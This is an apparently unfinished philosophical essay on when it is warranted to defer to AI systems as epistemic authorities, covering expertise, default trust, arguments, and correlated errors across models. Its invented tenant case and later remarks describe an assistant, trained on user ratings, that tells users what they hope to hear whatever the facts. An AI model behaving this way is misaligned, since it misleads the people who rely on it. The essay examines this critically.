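# When deferring to AI systems as epistemic authorities is warranted

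## What deference is and what would make it warranted

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, deference means believing something, or moving one's confidence towards it, because a source says it, without judging the source's grounds oneself. Most of what people believe about medicine, physics or distant events comes from deference. The source used to be a person or an institution, but now it is often an AI system, such as a program that reads X-rays or a chatbot that answers users' questions. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when it is rational to defer to such systems, particularly where they are more accurate than human experts. He warns against both blind deference, which takes on a system's biases and hidden errors, and irrational scepticism, which rejects better judgments in favour of worse ones.

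The problem of when to defer is at least as old as Plato. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, finds it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Much of the modern discussion starts from *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985). Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needs its carburettor rebuilt. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He also failed to master first-year calculus, and so suspects that the evidence for relativity is permanently beyond him. If all such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Hardwig takes this to be absurd and concludes that being rational sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself.

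### What counts as deferring

Much of what people do with AI systems is not deference. Someone who has a chatbot shorten a letter, then reads the result and decides whether it will do, has used a tool, and none of their beliefs depends on trusting the chatbot. The distinction is less clear with instruments, since a person who reads a thermometer believes that it is 12 degrees outside without examining the grounds for that belief. Jäger (2022) notes in *Epistemic Authority* that people do speak of instruments as having authority, though he thinks the authority of persons is more fundamental, since instruments are products of people's knowledge. For present purposes, a person who believes something because a device's output states it is deferring, whether to the device or to its makers.

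Persuasion by argument differs from deference. Goldman describes a hearer who can tell for himself that an expert's premises are true and that they support her conclusion. That hearer now has his own reasons and could forget who supplied them. Another hearer, who follows little of the argument but infers from how the expert handled objections that she probably knows her subject, is deferring. The two are easy to confuse with a chatbot, because it can produce an argument along with almost any answer. A reader who accepts premises he cannot check is still deferring to the chatbot, about the premises rather than directly about the conclusion.

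People can also act on advice without believing it. To avoid an argument with her passenger, a driver may take the detour her navigation app proposes even though she is sure the old road is quicker. Jäger reports a similar point from the philosopher McMyler, that one can obey a practical authority without trusting it to command the right action, but cannot believe an epistemic authority without trusting it for the truth. This distinction matters for measuring deference, because a record of people following an AI's recommendations shows what they did and is only indirect evidence of what they came to believe.

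### Experts and authorities

An expert passes an absolute threshold of knowledge and skill in a domain, regardless of who is asking. By Goldman's definition, experts have more true beliefs in their domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people, but that alone is not enough. If nearly everyone is full of errors about a subject and Jones avoids a few of them, Jones is still not an expert. An expert also needs a substantial body of true beliefs, though Goldman admits that this threshold is very vague, and the skill to work out true answers to new questions. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not that belief is true.

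Hardwig and Grundmann both criticize definitions that link expertise to truth. Hardwig points out that if experts are by definition the people who have the truth, it will often be impossible to say who they are, even for another expert. He prefers to look for sustained and systematic inquiry, which makes error less likely without ruling it out. In *Experts*, Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a close friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who answers any question at once. Max can therefore acquire true mathematical beliefs almost without limit, yet nobody would call him a mathematician. Grundmann thinks this case refutes even the best definition based purely on truth. His own proposal adds that an expert must have more of the relevant evidence than most people and reason from it more reliably.

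Max may be no expert, but for someone who has never met Andrew he is well worth asking. The notion that covers him is epistemic authority, which is relative to a person: an epistemic authority is a source substantially better placed than *that* person to reach the truth in some domain. Lange adopts a fuller definition from Jäger. On it, A is a recognised authority for a person S, in a given domain, at a given time and relative to a goal such as knowledge, when two things hold:

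- S truly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach that goal in that domain.
- A has this ability because A really is in a substantially advanced position compared with S.

Jäger illustrates how much authority differs from expertise. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without knowing much ichthyology, and most parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their young children. A brilliant specialist who cannot or will not help anybody else is an expert but, on the fuller definition, nobody's authority. Because the definition includes the word "substantially", Jäger would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

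He calls the core of the definition, actual superiority regardless of what S believes, *de facto* authority. This notion is more convenient for asking whether someone should trust a source, because the full definition already includes a true belief about how good the source is, which the person is still trying to reach. Under either definition, authority depends on who is asking. A program that judges skin lesions correctly four times in five could be an authority for someone whose own guesses are little better than chance, but not for a dermatologist who does as well unaided. Lange calls an AI system that fills this role for some person in some domain an artificial epistemic authority.

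### Warrant and truth

Deference is warranted when the person has adequate reason for it, given what they can know about the source, whether or not the belief turns out to be true. Suppose a patient asks several physicians which local cardiologist is best, goes to the one they recommend, and believes the cardiologist's diagnosis, which turns out to be wrong. The patient has made no mistake in reasoning and would be right to choose the same way next time. Hardwig accepts that a layperson can have good reasons for a false belief, even when the expert had no good reasons for it.

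An example from Goldman illustrates the reverse case. A man sitting in his parked car with his eyes closed hears someone nearby describing the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to believe what he hears. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. If he still believes the descriptions, and the next car happens to match, his belief is true but unwarranted.

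Philosophers use the word "warrant" in more than one way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains that, for Tyler Burge, a warranted belief is one reached by a good route to truth, though such a route can occasionally lead to a false belief. Burge divides warrant into justification, which rests on reasons the person could find on reflection, and entitlement, which a person can have without being able to say what it consists in. Small children, for example, are entitled to believe their eyes. Warranted deference, as defined above, is closer to justification because, as Goldman points out, a hearer who has to choose between two speakers who contradict each other can use only the grounds available to him, not those that only the speakers can access.

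### Does trust need evidence?

Hardwig describes the layperson's position as one in which a layperson, B, has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe that p, where p is any claim for which evidence exists. B's reasons don't strengthen the case for p. They only support the belief that A knows what she is talking about, and B is badly placed to judge even that. B can expose the more obvious quacks by asking shrewd questions, but confirming a suspicion about a doctor generally requires knowing what doctors know. B can ask other doctors, but then B depends on them. In a later paper, from 1991, Hardwig called this kind of trust blind, or at one point "at least partially blind".

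Goldman objects to calling a layperson's trust "blind", which seems to imply that it could never be rationally justified. He agrees that the layperson lacks the expert's reasons, but argues that the layperson may have other reasons for thinking that the expert has good ones. The 1985 formula already allows nearly the same thing, so the two men are closer than the word "blind" suggests. They disagree mainly about how much a layperson can find out without relying on another expert. In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) returns to the same cases and proposes a way for such trust to ground both justification and knowledge.

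Burge and another philosopher, Richard Foley, require less of the hearer than either view above. Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept what someone presents as true, provided it is intelligible and there are no stronger reasons against doing so. In an example from Graham (2016), *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, you ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. On Burge's view, you may believe her without prior evidence that she is honest. Foley likewise thinks it is reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us when we have no special information about their reliability. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, rejects Foley's view, holding that there is no rational presumption that others are trustworthy and that we have to find out by observation whom to trust and when.

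If people have a default right to believe what they are told, whether it extends to chatbots depends on what grounds it. On Graham's reconstruction, Burge holds that an intelligible assertion is a sign of a rational source, and that we can know this without gathering evidence. A chatbot's sentences are intelligible, but it is disputed whether they come from a rational source. On Goldman's reading, Foley grounds the right in our trust in ourselves and other people's similarity to us, but an AI system resembles us in some respects and differs greatly in others. Graham grants the Acceptance Principle, Burge's version of the default right, but thinks Burge fails to derive it from the nature of reason alone. If the principle holds instead because of contingent facts about human social life, it may not hold for machines that are not part of that life.

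Burge's entitlement also requires that believing what one is told be reliable in *normal* conditions, which Graham takes to be roughly the conditions in which our ability to understand speech took shape. The entitlement survives if those conditions lapse without our noticing, but someone who knows they are reading a machine's output seems to have noticed. There may still be a default right to believe an AI system, but it needs its own argument, because the arguments for a default right to believe other people do not automatically extend to machines.

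Goldman declines to settle the general theory, though he tentatively suggests that children may have decent evidence for trusting people, because they can see early on that speakers mostly talk about what is in front of them. His main point is that evidence about the speaker matters whichever side is right. If a passer-by makes a sophisticated mathematical claim, it matters whether you recognise a professor of mathematics or see a nine-year-old. Defenders of the default can accept this, since they always allowed that stronger reasons might override it. The default doesn't help when two putative experts contradict each other, because the hearer cannot be entitled, all things considered, to believe both. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use. His approach seems like the right starting point for AI advisers, if only because both camps agree that what a person learns about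 a source can destroy their warrant for trusting it.

### Three cases

The following cases are invented, but they keep the abstractions honest.

Suppose a clinic uses a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions as suspicious or harmless. Its developers checked it against biopsies from a large group of patients, recorded the patients' ages and skin types, and published how often it was right. A patient who resembles that group is told that her lesion is harmless, and she believes it. She cannot read the image herself, but her deference is warranted because she can find out how accurate the program was for people like her. This is so even though the verdict will be wrong for a few such patients. A man whose skin type was not included in the test group would lack most of her reason to believe the same verdict from the same program.

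In the second case, someone asks a general-purpose chatbot whether a new prescription is safe to take with an old one, and gets a prompt, clear answer. Nobody has tested the chatbot on questions about drug interactions. It may well be right, and it may even be a *de facto* authority on the subject for this person, but nobody is in a position to say so. Hardwig remarks that rational deference becomes impossible when a layperson cannot find out who the experts are. A defender of the default might still allow the person a weak right to believe the answer. But Jäger observes that people choose their authorities more carefully when their lives depend on having the right view, and a person's life can depend on being right about a drug interaction.

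The third case concerns an assistant that learned to give answers users like because its developers trained it on users' ratings. A tenant asks whether his landlord may keep his deposit, and he plainly hopes not. The assistant tells him that the landlord may not, which happens to be correct, but it would have said the same if the law had favoured the landlord. The assistant is like the blindfolded man, except that the tenant cannot see that its answer doesn't depend on the facts. Burge and Foley might grant him a provisional right to believe the answer. On Goldman's approach he had little basis for believing it, since he knew nothing that bore on the assistant's accuracy about tenancy law. If he later learns how the developers trained it, he acquires what philosophers call a defeater, information that removes the justification for a belief. This defeater removes his reason for accepting the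 assistant's answer but gives him no evidence about whether the landlord may keep the deposit.

Jäger's survey of the field separates several questions that these cases run together. One is what makes a source an authority, and whether a program that may have no beliefs could be one. Another is how a person could know that a source is an authority. The patient had a published test to go by, but the person with two prescriptions had nothing comparable. A third is how much weight the authority's verdict should get. If the patient has noticed that her mole changed shape last month, which a single photograph cannot show, should the classifier's verdict replace that reason, or should she weigh the two together? The tenant's case raises a question that is not on Jäger's list, which is whether the assistant's answer engaged his reasoning or bypassed it. The assistant changed his mind by telling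 him what he hoped to hear, and it could have led him to a falsehood in the same way.

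## Whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority

Lange adopts Jäger's definition of authority, which does not mention the authority's beliefs. A grandmother who explains how fish breathe meets that definition and also believes what she says. A program that classifies skin lesions probably believes nothing, and philosophers disagree about whether that disqualifies it as an authority.

### Beliefs or reliability

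Lange divides existing accounts into belief-based and functional ones. Belief-based accounts, which he illustrates with Goldman's later work, require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate the reasons for its judgements. Functional accounts require only that the source be better placed to provide reliable knowledge.

Belief-based accounts lead to a short argument that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, cannot be epistemic authorities. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues roughly that an authority knows or understands much more about its domain than novices do, that knowing and understanding require mental states such as belief, and that language models have no such states.

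In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald finds this argument hard to reconcile with how people use these systems, because the relationship between a user and a language model has much the same structure as the one between a novice and a human authority. A novice who hears two experts contradict each other has to work out which of them to trust, and so does a user who gets contradictory answers from two AI systems. Hauswald sees three ways to resolve the conflict: deny that language models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs after all, or change the definition of an authority.

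Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, mentions several philosophers who take seriously the idea that AI systems have beliefs, though he thinks we should presume for now that current systems have no mental states. Hauswald prefers to change the definition of an epistemic authority so that it doesn't require beliefs. According to Bell, Hauswald starts from what people defer to and finds cases, unrelated to AI, in which they defer to something that has no beliefs. On Hauswald's account, people defer to a source when they take facts about it, such as its outputs, as signs of the truth that are strong enough to settle what they should believe. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably related to whether the claims in question are true, and anything that provides such signs is an authority.

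Lange reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. He finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities, and he counts this as a reason to reject belief-based accounts. This is unlikely to persuade anyone who holds such an account, since they can reply that people merely *treat* AI systems as authorities. Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, calls a source a "false authority" if people wrongly believe it is in a position to help them reach their epistemic goals. If the belief-based account is right, chatbots might be false authorities on a very large scale, so the case for artificial authorities needs more support than this intuition.

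### The case in premises

Lange also argues that AI systems already provide helpful information and reliable advice, and that in some applications they produce fewer false alarms and miss fewer cases than human experts. He compares the gap between system and user to the gap between expert and layperson, and adds that AI systems, like human experts, often reason in ways a layperson cannot follow. This similarity doesn't directly show that AI systems can be epistemic authorities, since an unreliable source can be just as opaque. But it does answer the objection that opacity rules out authority, because if it did, most human experts would not be authorities for laypeople either.

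Together with Hauswald's account, these grounds give the following argument:

1. A source is an epistemic authority for a person in a domain if it is substantially better placed than she is to reach the truth there, and its outputs are reliable enough signs of the truth that she should believe what they indicate.
2. In some domains, some AI systems give correct answers far more often than many of the people who consult them would on their own.
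3. This advantage is not a fluke, so it carries over to new questions of the same kind.
4. Those people can obtain the answers and use them.
5. So, for those people in those domains, some AI systems are epistemic authorities.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical and need separate evidence for each system and domain. Lange claims only that some systems qualify. He cites a 2023 finding that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions depended partly on the order of the options, a kind of result that would count against premise 3. Most of the philosophical dispute, however, is about premise 1.

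Bell objects that Hauswald's account counts too many things as epistemic authorities. A tree's rings indicate its age so reliably that anyone who counts them should believe the result. On Hauswald's account, the rings would therefore be an epistemic authority, which Bell finds clearly unacceptable because it reduces authority to mere reliability.

One could accept the conclusion about trees, but strengthening the premise seems better. Goldman required experts to have the skill to work out answers to new questions, which a tree lacks. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) discusses a similar idea from the philosopher Ramón Alvarado. A stethoscope helps a doctor gather information, but an AI system also processes it, for example by drawing a conclusion from an X-ray that the doctor would otherwise have drawn. Requiring an authority to work out answers to new questions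 across a domain excludes the tree but not the skin-lesion classifier.

Unfortunately, this standard also counts a pocket calculator as an epistemic authority. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that people don't usually regard calculators, maps or clocks as epistemic authorities, and that trust in such things depends on their design and on users' confidence that they work. Perhaps the only reason we don't call calculators authorities is that their domain is narrow and their results are easy to check. If so, there is no sharp line between a sophisticated instrument and an authority.

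Majszak and Sartori (2026) accept something like this in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, where they answer Boisseau's argument against the popular analogy between AI systems and human experts. In their view, the analogy was meant to show only that AI systems can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that they are experts. They also hold that AI is a new kind of case, in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. This second claim is bolder, and the argument above doesn't need it, because its conclusion is about authority rather than expertise.

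### Accuracy without understanding

In *Experts or Authorities*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) draw on virtue epistemology, which evaluates beliefs by the intellectual abilities and character of the person who holds them. They argue that no degree of predictive accuracy makes a system an expert, because expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. As Kerasidou and Kerasidou summarize this view, an agent who understands something can recognize that it is true, appreciate why its truth matters, and act on it.

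Whether an AI system understands its subject matters in practice, because understanding can affect reliability. Suppose a nurse accidentally uploads a photograph of a coffee stain to a skin-lesion classifier that can only output "suspicious" or "harmless". The classifier will output one of the two, whereas a dermatologist would see at once that something had gone wrong. An expert who understands her subject can often tell when a question lies outside it, and tests on ordinary cases may not reveal that a system lacks this ability.

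But it falls short as an objection to artificial authorities, because authority doesn't require expertise. Max, for example, gets his mathematics from his friend Andrew, who is an authority for him without being an expert. Ferrario and colleagues may not disagree. According to IBME's *New Publication*, an announcement of their paper by a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich, they allow AI systems a weak form of authority in certain contexts.

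A virtue epistemologist could respond that Max's answers are only worth having because Andrew understands mathematics. Perhaps authority always derives from somebody's understanding, even if the person or device that delivers the answer has none. This would fit Jäger's view that the authority of instruments depends on the knowledge of the people who made them. That view works for a thermometer but less well for a system that learns from data, because, as Ferrario and colleagues themselves emphasize, the designer's knowledge and intentions don't fully determine what such a system does. Suppose a classifier picks up a sign of melanoma that no dermatologist has noticed. The sign makes its verdict more accurate, though nobody understands the connection. We must then say either that the classifier lacks authority exactly where it is most useful, or that authority doesn't need understanding. I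 find it hard to see any reason to say the former except a prior commitment to virtue epistemology.

Ferrario and colleagues also offer a positive proposal, drawing on the theory of distributed cognition, which treats thinking as something that people and their tools can do together. They argue that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of her own work, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority, and that this hybrid is what we should trust. The proposal makes good sense for a patient whose dermatologist uses a classifier well, but it offers less to people who consult a system without an expert in between. A person who asks a chatbot about two prescriptions is the only human in the pair, and she hardly becomes an expert on drug interactions by asking. The problem also extends beyond chatbots. Kerasidou and Kerasidou note that the UK's National Institute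 for Health and Care Excellence recently approved a skin-cancer detection system that can also work autonomously.

### Correlations and causes

Kerasidou and Kerasidou's own objection concerns what a medical AI system can know rather than what kind of agent it is. They adopt Dylan Popowicz's view that authority in medicine belongs primarily to a method of inquiry, and to doctors only because they have mastered it. They say that medicine's method uses observation and experiment to test hypotheses about causes. Machine learning looks for correlations in large amounts of data without a theory, and what it finds may not hold outside the setting the data came from. They conclude that as long as medicine seeks to know why things happen as well as what happens, AI systems cannot be authorities in it and should instead be tools for doctors.

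The bioethicist Alex London has argued that medicine often does without causal explanations. Lithium stabilizes mood, for example, but it is unclear why. London thinks the ability to produce good results matters more than the ability to explain them. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine tries to close such gaps, for instance through randomized controlled trials, rather than simply accepting them. They add that if we accept something merely because it works, our reason is pragmatic, not epistemic.

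This reply seems to fail. A randomized trial can show that lithium causes an improvement without showing how, and the two authors themselves say that evidence-based medicine ranks trials near the top of its hierarchy of evidence and reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom. If patients may defer to doctors based on such trials, not knowing the mechanism can't rule out authority. The contrast between pragmatic and epistemic reasons doesn't help either. If a classifier has usually been right about lesions like this one, its record is evidence that its present verdict is true, and evidence of truth is an epistemic reason.

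The objection does show that a system's authority can be narrower than it looks. Whether a lesion is malignant is a question about how things are, and a correlation that holds among similar patients can answer it. Whether a drug would help is a question about what would happen if the patient took it, and here correlations can mislead. Suppose doctors give a powerful drug mainly to their sickest patients. A model trained on the hospital's records could find that people who take the drug die more often, and on that basis count it as dangerous for someone whose life it would save. So a system might be an authority on diagnosis without being one on treatment. (The point applies less clearly to chatbots, whose training data can include published reports of clinical trials.)

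Popowicz thinks the doctor's role is to help a patient see what counts as a good reason, rather than to give her a belief that replaces her own, because the right treatment for her depends partly on her circumstances and values. This suggests a further limit on AI systems, since a classifier that outputs a single word can't give that help, however accurate it is.

### Indifference to truth

Mizrahi argues that if language models are "bullshit machines", they don't deserve the respect due to an epistemic authority. The term draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true. The charge is somewhat plausible because developers first train language models to predict text, and likely text isn't always true.

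Hauswald responded in the same journal, the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" A source's reliability is how often it is right, which is different from whether it cares about the truth. In people the two are connected, because a speaker who doesn't care about the truth has little to keep him accurate. But a thermometer is accurate without caring about the truth, because its makers designed and checked it to be. Training and testing might make an AI system reliable in the same way.

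Much depends on what Mizrahi means by "bullshit". In *Output first*, a talk on this debate, Wyatt proposes dropping Frankfurt's notion for language models and judging them by the quality of their outputs. If Mizrahi means Frankfurt's notion, language models may be bullshit machines, but it doesn't follow that their answers are unreliable. If he means something like Wyatt's, a bullshit machine produces poor outputs by definition and clearly shouldn't be an authority. But then we have to test a given model to find out whether it is one, and the result could differ between chemistry and tenancy law.

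The tenant's assistant from the previous section illustrates the remaining worry. It was unreliable because it was trained on users' ratings, not because it lacked concern for the law. Someone deciding whether to defer to a system therefore has reason to ask what its training rewarded, and how far that can diverge from the truth.

### Accountability, blame and trust

Mizrahi's second argument is that language models cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility for their outputs or answer for them. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) draws the related conclusion that humans must keep final responsibility for evaluating answers, however capable AI systems become, because nobody can delegate accountability to a system that cannot bear it.

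Accountability matters to a hearer partly because a speaker who will have to answer for mistakes has a motive to be careful. But other things can make a source accurate. A navigator in 1900 could have good reason to believe a table of logarithms even if its compiler was long dead and could not be held to account for errors. Accountability also gives people someone to turn to when things go wrong, which is valuable but has no bearing on whether the answer is true. So Mizrahi's premise seems too strong if an "authority" is only a source that people have good reason to believe. It is more plausible if an authority is also someone we can trust the way we trust a person.

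Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, reports a widely held view that collaborative science needs trust, which is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. On this view, a patient can rely on a classifier but not trust it. If it fails her, she may be disappointed, but it makes no sense to resent it as she might resent a careless doctor. Others use "trust" more broadly. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) counts an AI agent as trustworthy if it is competent, falsifiable and "virtuous" in its behaviour, and calls for technical and social structures that let people verify its output.

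The dispute over authority also affects who can be blamed. Jäger divides false authorities into quacks, who wrongly believe they are competent, and charlatans, who believe or know they are incompetent. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it is neither, even when people wrongly take it for an authority on drug interactions. But a company that sold the chatbot as a medical adviser knowing it was incompetent would resemble a charlatan, and one that sincerely overrated it would resemble a quack. Calling the chatbot the authority makes it easier to overlook the people behind it.

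The dispute makes much less difference to what a user should believe. Bell suspects that no definition of epistemic authority is the correct one, because philosophers created the category for their own theoretical purposes, and he points out that redefining the term doesn't help anyone decide which of two AI systems to believe. He recommends reasoning about a system as if it were a human adviser, except where a known difference between them matters to the question. A person choosing between two human experts would look at their track records and biases, because these help show who is likely to be right, and they do so whether or not the source has beliefs. A defender of the belief-based account would say the patient with the harmless lesion is relying on a good instrument, and Hauswald would say she is deferring to an authority, but both can agree that the classifier's published results give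 her reason to believe its verdict.

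## How a novice can judge an AI adviser

The patient with the harmless lesion could look up how often her classifier had been right. Suppose instead that a woman asks two chatbots whether her new prescription is safe to take with her old one, and one says yes while the other says no. She faces what Goldman calls the novice/two-expert problem, which is how someone who remains a novice can justifiably decide which of two putative experts to believe. She can't rely on her own opinion about drug interactions, since she has none that she trusts. Goldman compares the novice to a juror choosing between two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

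Goldman's five kinds of evidence are the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (people who judge who is an expert), signs of interest or bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of the five, but a novice often can't get them. He had human experts in mind, and some of these kinds of evidence are much weaker when the adviser is a language model.

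### Arguments

Goldman calls a novice's justification *direct* if she can check an expert's argument for herself, and *indirect* if she only infers, from how the expert argues, that the expert is probably right.

Direct justification is hard to get because experts' arguments are full of esoteric statements, which the novice can't check herself. Statements she can check are exoteric. Suppose the tenant's assistant argues that the landlord must return his deposit because an article of the housing code requires it and the tenant gave proper notice. The tenant knows whether he gave notice, and he can look up whether the article exists. But he can't check whether the article covers his kind of lease or whether a court has since narrowed it, so those questions are esoteric for him.

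This kind of justification works well for AI advisers, because it doesn't depend on who produced the argument. A proof that a reader can follow line by line is as good from a chatbot as from a mathematician, and a chatbot will split a hard step into easier ones as often as the reader asks. Checking the exoteric parts can also expose a bad answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models without internet access on 1,042 questions. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist. A layperson can discover that a provision doesn't exist but will often miss that a real one is the wrong one, so confirming that a cited provision exists gives only weak evidence for the answer.

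Indirect justification suffers much more. In Goldman's example, one expert rebuts all of her opponent's evidence, while the opponent never rebuts hers. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but he may reasonably take the pattern as a sign that she knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too. Grundmann doubts that skill in debate is substantial evidence of expertise. A quack may perform as well as a real expert, and a novice would need expertise to count only the good rebuttals.

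The one-sided pattern in Goldman's example will rarely arise with language models, because a chatbot can produce a fluent rebuttal to almost anything, including its own previous answer. A sign of expertise is useful only if experts show it more often than non-experts do, and this is no longer true of fluency. When Manrique and colleagues scored models' free-text answers for relevance to the question and for factual correctness, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for correctness, and the two scores were negatively correlated (−0.46).

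Goldman also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in the sophists' day and still is in adversarial courts. Developers create a similar incentive when they train chatbots on users' ratings. Users can tell whether an answer sounds expert more easily than whether it is correct, so the training may reward sounding expert as well as being correct.

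Many systems now display a "chain of thought", the text a model generates before its final answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a conceptual paper with no experiment of its own, Lack and colleagues argue against treating this text as an explanation, though it seems to offer what Goldman's novice would want, a view of the expert at work. The text can make a model's answers more accurate, but they cite studies showing that it doesn't always reflect the process that led to the answer. Users often see even less, such as a summary by a smaller model or a label like "analysing". Lack and colleagues think such displays make a system look like a reasoner, and that people then defer to it if they also believe it knows better than they do. They recommend actively discouraging the practice of asking models to give users reasons.

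That recommendation seems too broad. A reader who can check the displayed steps can use them to justify the conclusion directly, even if the model didn't use them. A tenant who learns from a chain of thought that his case depends on whether he gave notice has learned something useful. But the criticism does apply to a reader who can't follow the steps and takes their orderly appearance as a sign of competence. That inference works only if the steps show how the model reached its answer, and often they may not.

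### Agreement

The woman with two prescriptions might ask several more chatbots and go with the majority. Goldman doubts that going with the majority is generally a good method, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more by polling the followers. The same is true of polling people who repeat a rumour they all heard from one source.

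He supports this with a calculation. Let H be the claim in question, here that the two drugs are safe together. When a novice learns that adviser X believes H, she should multiply her odds on H by this likelihood ratio:

P(X believes H, given that H is true) / P(X believes H, given that H is false)

If she then learns that adviser Y believes H too, she should multiply her odds again, by:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

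A blind follower of X agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1, their ratio is 1, and the novice's odds don't change. Goldman's result also covers advisers who are not blind followers. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence, even if Y agrees only 40% of the time. Goldman calls such a Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X.

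Suppose the novice starts at 50%, and model X is four times as likely to endorse H if it is true as if it is false. X's endorsement takes her odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The effect of a further endorsement from model Y depends on how Y's verdicts are related to X's:

| Model Y | Chance that Y agrees if X is right | Chance that Y agrees if X is wrong | Novice's confidence after both endorse H |
|---|---|---|---|
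| Independent and as good as X | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| A copy of X | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| A reflector that often fails to agree | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 86% |

In the last row, Y's endorsement multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises them from 4:1 to 6:1.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general truth. He argues that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. But he thinks the principle hints at something important, which he explains using economists' work on information cascades, where people copy the choices of those who went before them.

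A follower can add evidence in at least one way. The calculation above treats X's reliability as known, but a novice is usually unsure of it. Suppose a hospital tests four models on drug interactions and builds its advice service on the best one. The service will always agree with that model, but the hospital's choice gives a patient a reason to think the model reliable. Goldman could accept this and say that the reason comes from the hospital's appraisal, which belongs under his next heading, rather than from the number of advisers who agree.

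Goldman discusses the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that we may assume experts are independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman rejects it because people in the same field so often learn from the same third parties. His objection seems at least as strong for language models, which can share both training data and training methods.

Different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026)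 found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, though that range comes from earlier research rather than from the same questions.

Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. Five smaller models, each prompted in two ways, served as ten judges, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The researchers estimate the effective number of independent judges with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation, and get about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right far more often, about 92% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of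 0.56. By the same formula, these three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

Those measured figures allow a rough version of the earlier calculation. If two such judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other makes the same mistake about 60% of the time. A novice who starts at 50% should be 92% confident after hearing one judge and about 95% confident after hearing both agree. If the judges' errors were independent, she could be more than 99% confident after hearing both agree.

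Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of the correlation, because when the key is wrong, two judges that both pick the better answer are counted as sharing an error. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the key's labels barely changed the correlation among the ten judges based on smaller models. But a few wrong labels could matter much more for judges that err on only 8% of items.

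A second model is still worth asking, mainly because it might disagree. On the same rough figures, it would contradict about 40% of the first model's mistakes, and a novice who sees two equally good advisers disagree knows she should look further. Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that independent wrong answers tend to scatter, so models rarely agree on one unless they share a misconception. Two models that separately give the same unusual dosage therefore provide more evidence than two that both answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question.

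She does better still with a second source that reaches its answer in a different way from the first. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second source might have evidence that doesn't come from the first, such as a separate experiment, or it might test the first source's reasons against objections that the first never considered. A pharmacist who looks up both drugs in a reference work has separate evidence. A second chatbot asked to find faults in the first one's answer provides the other kind of check, but only if it can recognize faults that the first one missed.

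### Appraisals by meta-experts

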